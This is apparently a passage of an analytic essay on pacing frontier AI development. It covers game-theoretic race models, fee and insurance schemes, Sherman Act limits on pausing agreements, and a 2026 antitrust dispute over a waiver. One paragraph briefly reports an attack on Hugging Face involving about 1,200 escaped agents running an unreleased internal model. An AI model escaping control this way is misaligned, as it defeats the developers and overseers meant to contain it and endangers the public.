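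If a firm's capability is A and its rival's is B, its profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The firm's payoff adds up these profits over time:

payoff = ∫₀^∞ e^(αA − βB) · e^(−Λ) · e^(−rt) dt

The second term is the probability that no disaster has happened by time t, where Λ is the cumulative disaster rate up to then. The third term discounts future profits at rate r.

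To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, let α be 0.5, β 0.3, r 0.3 and g 0.5, with time in years, and suppose the disaster rate is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. A year of racing then raises a firm's profit by about 65% if its rival stands still, and a year of racing by the rival cuts the firm's profit by about 26%.

Suppose both firms are at the threshold and slow from 1 to 0.5 units of progress a year. Each firm's own slowdown lowers the growth rate of its profit by 25 percentage points, but it regains 15 points because its rival slows too. Both firms therefore lose 10 points, and they prefer slowing together if racing would bring a disaster rate above 10% a year. A firm that slows while its rival races does not regain the 15 points, so it would prefer to slow only if the disaster rate were above 25% and it were ahead, since otherwise its rival sets the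 frontier.

In general, these two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, and they divide the model into three regions. The table gives payoffs as multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Disaster rate | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% a year | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% a year | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

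When the disaster rate rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising rate does.

In the middle region, the same two firms may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by slowing alone. A coalition may therefore need only to coordinate its members' expectations, for example by having them announce the same pace on the same day. A firm that slowed after such an announcement would not be conforming in Krehbiel's sense.

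Announcements would achieve nothing at a disaster rate of 5%. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least 6.7 whatever its rival does, so even the threat of retaliation cannot keep firms pacing permanently. Something has to lower the payoff from racing, but the firms have no reason to arrange this themselves, since both earn more when both race. The pressure would have to come from a government, or from owners who care about harm to other people, which the firms in the model ignore.

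Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 4% and 10%, and firms facing a 15% rate would no longer be in the region where both could go on racing. The example simplifies by treating the speed of safety research as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. If safety research depends on having capable models to study, a slowdown helps more at some stages than at others.

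Pacing also has to start before the frontier gets too far ahead of safety. At a 15% disaster rate, two tied firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. If it needed longer, they would race instead, because they would lose too much growth and run too much risk while waiting. If one firm is ahead, the equilibrium with pacing has the leader wait while the follower races to catch up. The leader therefore gives up its commercial advantage in this model, whereas Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would let developers keep theirs.

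### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

In the model so far, each firm sees what the other is doing. Real developers train and use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond. With g at 0.5, a one-year lag gives the firm a lead of half a unit, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

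The next table applies their formula to the same invented numbers.

| Disaster rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | About 4 months |
| 12% a year | About 8 months |
| 15% a year | About 22 months |
| 25% a year or more | Any lag |

At 11%, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but if the lag is a year, each gains by cheating. A coalition would then have reason to penalize its own members. Pacing is worth 5 times annual profit and cheating about 5.46 times, so a fine of half a year's profit, payable when the cheating was discovered, would be enough to deter it.

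Revealing internal progress sooner would have the same effect without a fine, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. OpenAI may ask its evaluators to delay publication, and a long enough delay would restore part of the lag.

The model also assumes that a capability creates risk only once the firm deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the 1,200 or so escaped agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. If secret development is dangerous immediately, a firm that cheats faces the danger before it earns anything from its lead. Cheating would then be less attractive than the model implies, but it would also do harm sooner.

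### Developers that differ

The two firms in the model are identical and want the same thing, so there is no median for them to conform to. The model therefore leaves out the differences between developers, although such differences matter greatly in a legislature or an alliance.

Suppose instead that three developers disagree only about the disaster rate, which they put at 5%, 15% and 30%. The first wants to race whatever the others do. The second would pace if it expected the others to. If all three acted on the median estimate of 15%, they could pace together, but the first would be giving up profit that it thought was safe to earn. This would be real conformity, and the model doesn't explain why the first developer would go along with it.

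A single developer's refusal could also make the agreement ineffective. Risk depends on the most advanced developer, so if two developers slow down and a third keeps racing, the frontier soon moves as fast as if all three had raced. An alliance can write a testing standard without its least willing member, but a limit on the pace of development won't work without that member once it can reach the frontier.

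When a firm quit in the product-testing example, the others reset their rule without counting its preferences. A developer that quit a pacing agreement would instead give the others a reason to quit, because their restraint would no longer reduce the risk by much. The threat of a general race might keep developers in the agreement, but it could also lead all of them to leave once one did.

A developer that is behind is a less serious problem. In the pacing equilibrium, such a developer may race until it catches up, so its refusal to slow down today does not show that it would refuse later. The group could admit it on terms that take effect only when it reaches the frontier.

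### Paying for safety, and insuring against disaster

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes funding safety research through a fee on deals between pairs of AI developers. A matchmaker would find two laboratories that could gain by sharing computing power, data or compatible discoveries. It would charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from their faster progress and spend the money on alignment. Laboratories would take part because finding a partner, negotiating terms and checking compliance on their own would cost more than the fee. A pair that later bypassed the matchmaker to avoid the fee would lose access to future deals.

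Kapelko builds on a model in which developers release too early because each fears being second. Suppose releasing first costs a developer 10, the second to release gets a fifth of the market, a disaster would cost each of them 100, and the release has an 80% chance of being safe. The developers then race to release as soon as the market is worth about 21, though going first isn't worth the risk until the market is worth about 47. The cost of a disaster doesn't slow them down, because each suffers it whoever releases first. If research raised the chance of a safe release to about 97%, the two market values would be equal.

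Both parties gain from every deal, so the scheme does not need anyone to conform. Its main weakness is that every deal also speeds up the race. The fees have to buy enough safety to offset this, and Kapelko proves that they can only if the research they fund does not itself add too much to capabilities. This condition is hard to meet because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product. When the condition fails, expanding the matchmaker's business does not fix the problem.

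Insurance could raise the cost of racing more directly. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse those that ignore its conditions. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this could reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI if governments made cover compulsory. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The mandate would focus on catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, and would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns.

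A mutual insurer would give rival developers a financial interest in each other's caution, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. Someone would also have to set its conditions of cover, which would raise the same questions about votes, boards and agendas that arise in business associations.

The central difficulty is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and prices prevent more harm than the cover encourages. Trout lists cases in which insurers failed at this, some because they charged too little to win business, which is one reason to prefer a single insurer. But nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, and a loss larger than the insurer could pay would have only a limited effect on the price. Trout concedes that the arrangement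 is unlikely to arise without a carefully designed mandate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

### What American antitrust law allows

A group of developers that wanted to impose burdens on its own members would face a legal obstacle in Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. They condemn a few kinds per se, meaning without hearing a justification. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this group, along with price fixing.

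*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, which carry very different legal risks.

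| Arrangement | What developers promise | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to pause after a failed test | Considerable, because courts may condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose warnings oblige all of them to pause | Lower, but one firm's failure still limits another's output |
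| Legal requirement | Nothing beyond obeying the law | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI already share an evaluator, METR, which works inside both companies. That alone is not the third arrangement, because neither company has publicly promised to pause if METR finds a problem at the other. Such promises would give both companies the assurance that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need, but would also increase their legal risk.

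Felstead (2026) states this conflict directly in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. A pause is more likely to last if developers commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish defectors. These measures also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The fine that would deter cheating in the earlier example could therefore be among the best evidence against the companies that agreed to it.

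Good intentions may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

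The law therefore hinders conformity more than it hinders agenda control, because conformity to a common pace requires promises and penalties that make an agreement easy to prove. Standards bodies have more freedom because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, as later amended, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to bodies that develop standards and to joint research under contract. Participants that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages. Felstead expects the act to cover joint work on safety tests but thinks it may not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

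A group of developers could still influence the pace of development through a standards body. Suppose two of five developers draft a test that their own models already pass and that a third developer's model will need six months of work to pass. If customers or regulators insist on the test, it delays the third developer without any agreement about speed. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its rivals' models reach the market. Under the rule of reason, a court can examine the facts to decide whether a particular test is a reasonable precaution or a way to hold back a competitor.

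Legal risk may also have kept pace off the agenda. Developers' lawyers had good reason to prefer texts about audits and disclosure to texts about speed, which could help explain why neither the accord nor the Paris Call limits the pace of development. If so, lawyers at every company contributed to an omission that looks like one company's agenda control.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to make them possible by granting a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman was open to federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a waiver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said OpenAI,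 Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety (Business Today).

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on September 18, claiming that an agreement to slow down would reduce the value of what they paid for. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are false. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They also cite Lehane's confirmation that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

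The suit tests whether companies can coordinate expectations in public without making an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a violation of section 1. A company that announces its own policy and hopes others will copy it should therefore be fairly safe. But the plaintiffs argue that this exchange amounted to an offer and acceptance. Lehane's statement probably helps them more than the essay does, although working on shared safety methods is different from promising to develop models more slowly.

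Much of the disagreement between Amodei and OpenAI arises because they are discussing different kinds of coordination. Evan Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on pace. Altman and Lehane were talking about safety work more generally, and Miller, an antitrust commentator at the law firm V&E, thinks existing law leaves more room for that than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight, another law firm, is more cautious about pacing agreements and finds that existing protections only partly cover them. Amodei therefore has a strong case for a waiver covering limits on speed, though OpenAI's position is reasonable for shared tests and evaluators.

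Opponents of a waiver were more worried about its effect on competition. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's headline. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion has some basis in the model, because firms in the middle region earn more when they all slow down. But a slowdown that raises profits can also make the public safer, so profit alone does not show that the companies' fears are insincere.

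For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI development needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

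Guidance would be quicker than legislation. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration in advance and tell the companies whether it expects to challenge it. The agencies could also replace the general guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. But under those guidelines, they presumed joint research legal only if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it, so the same presumption would probably not help a group of all the leading developers. As Felstead observes, guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a later administration can change its priorities.

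A waiver that covered only conversations would also solve only part of the problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe. It could help developers in the middle region form the same expectations. If a long lag makes cheating profitable, developers would also need permission to check for cheating and punish it. Permission to talk would make no difference if each developer prefers to race.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A statutory limit would remove the antitrust problem, since developers obeying a law are not conspiring. It could also bind American developers that would not have signed a voluntary agreement. Developers in other countries could still advance the frontier, which is why the third step of Amodei's original plan was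 coordination between governments.
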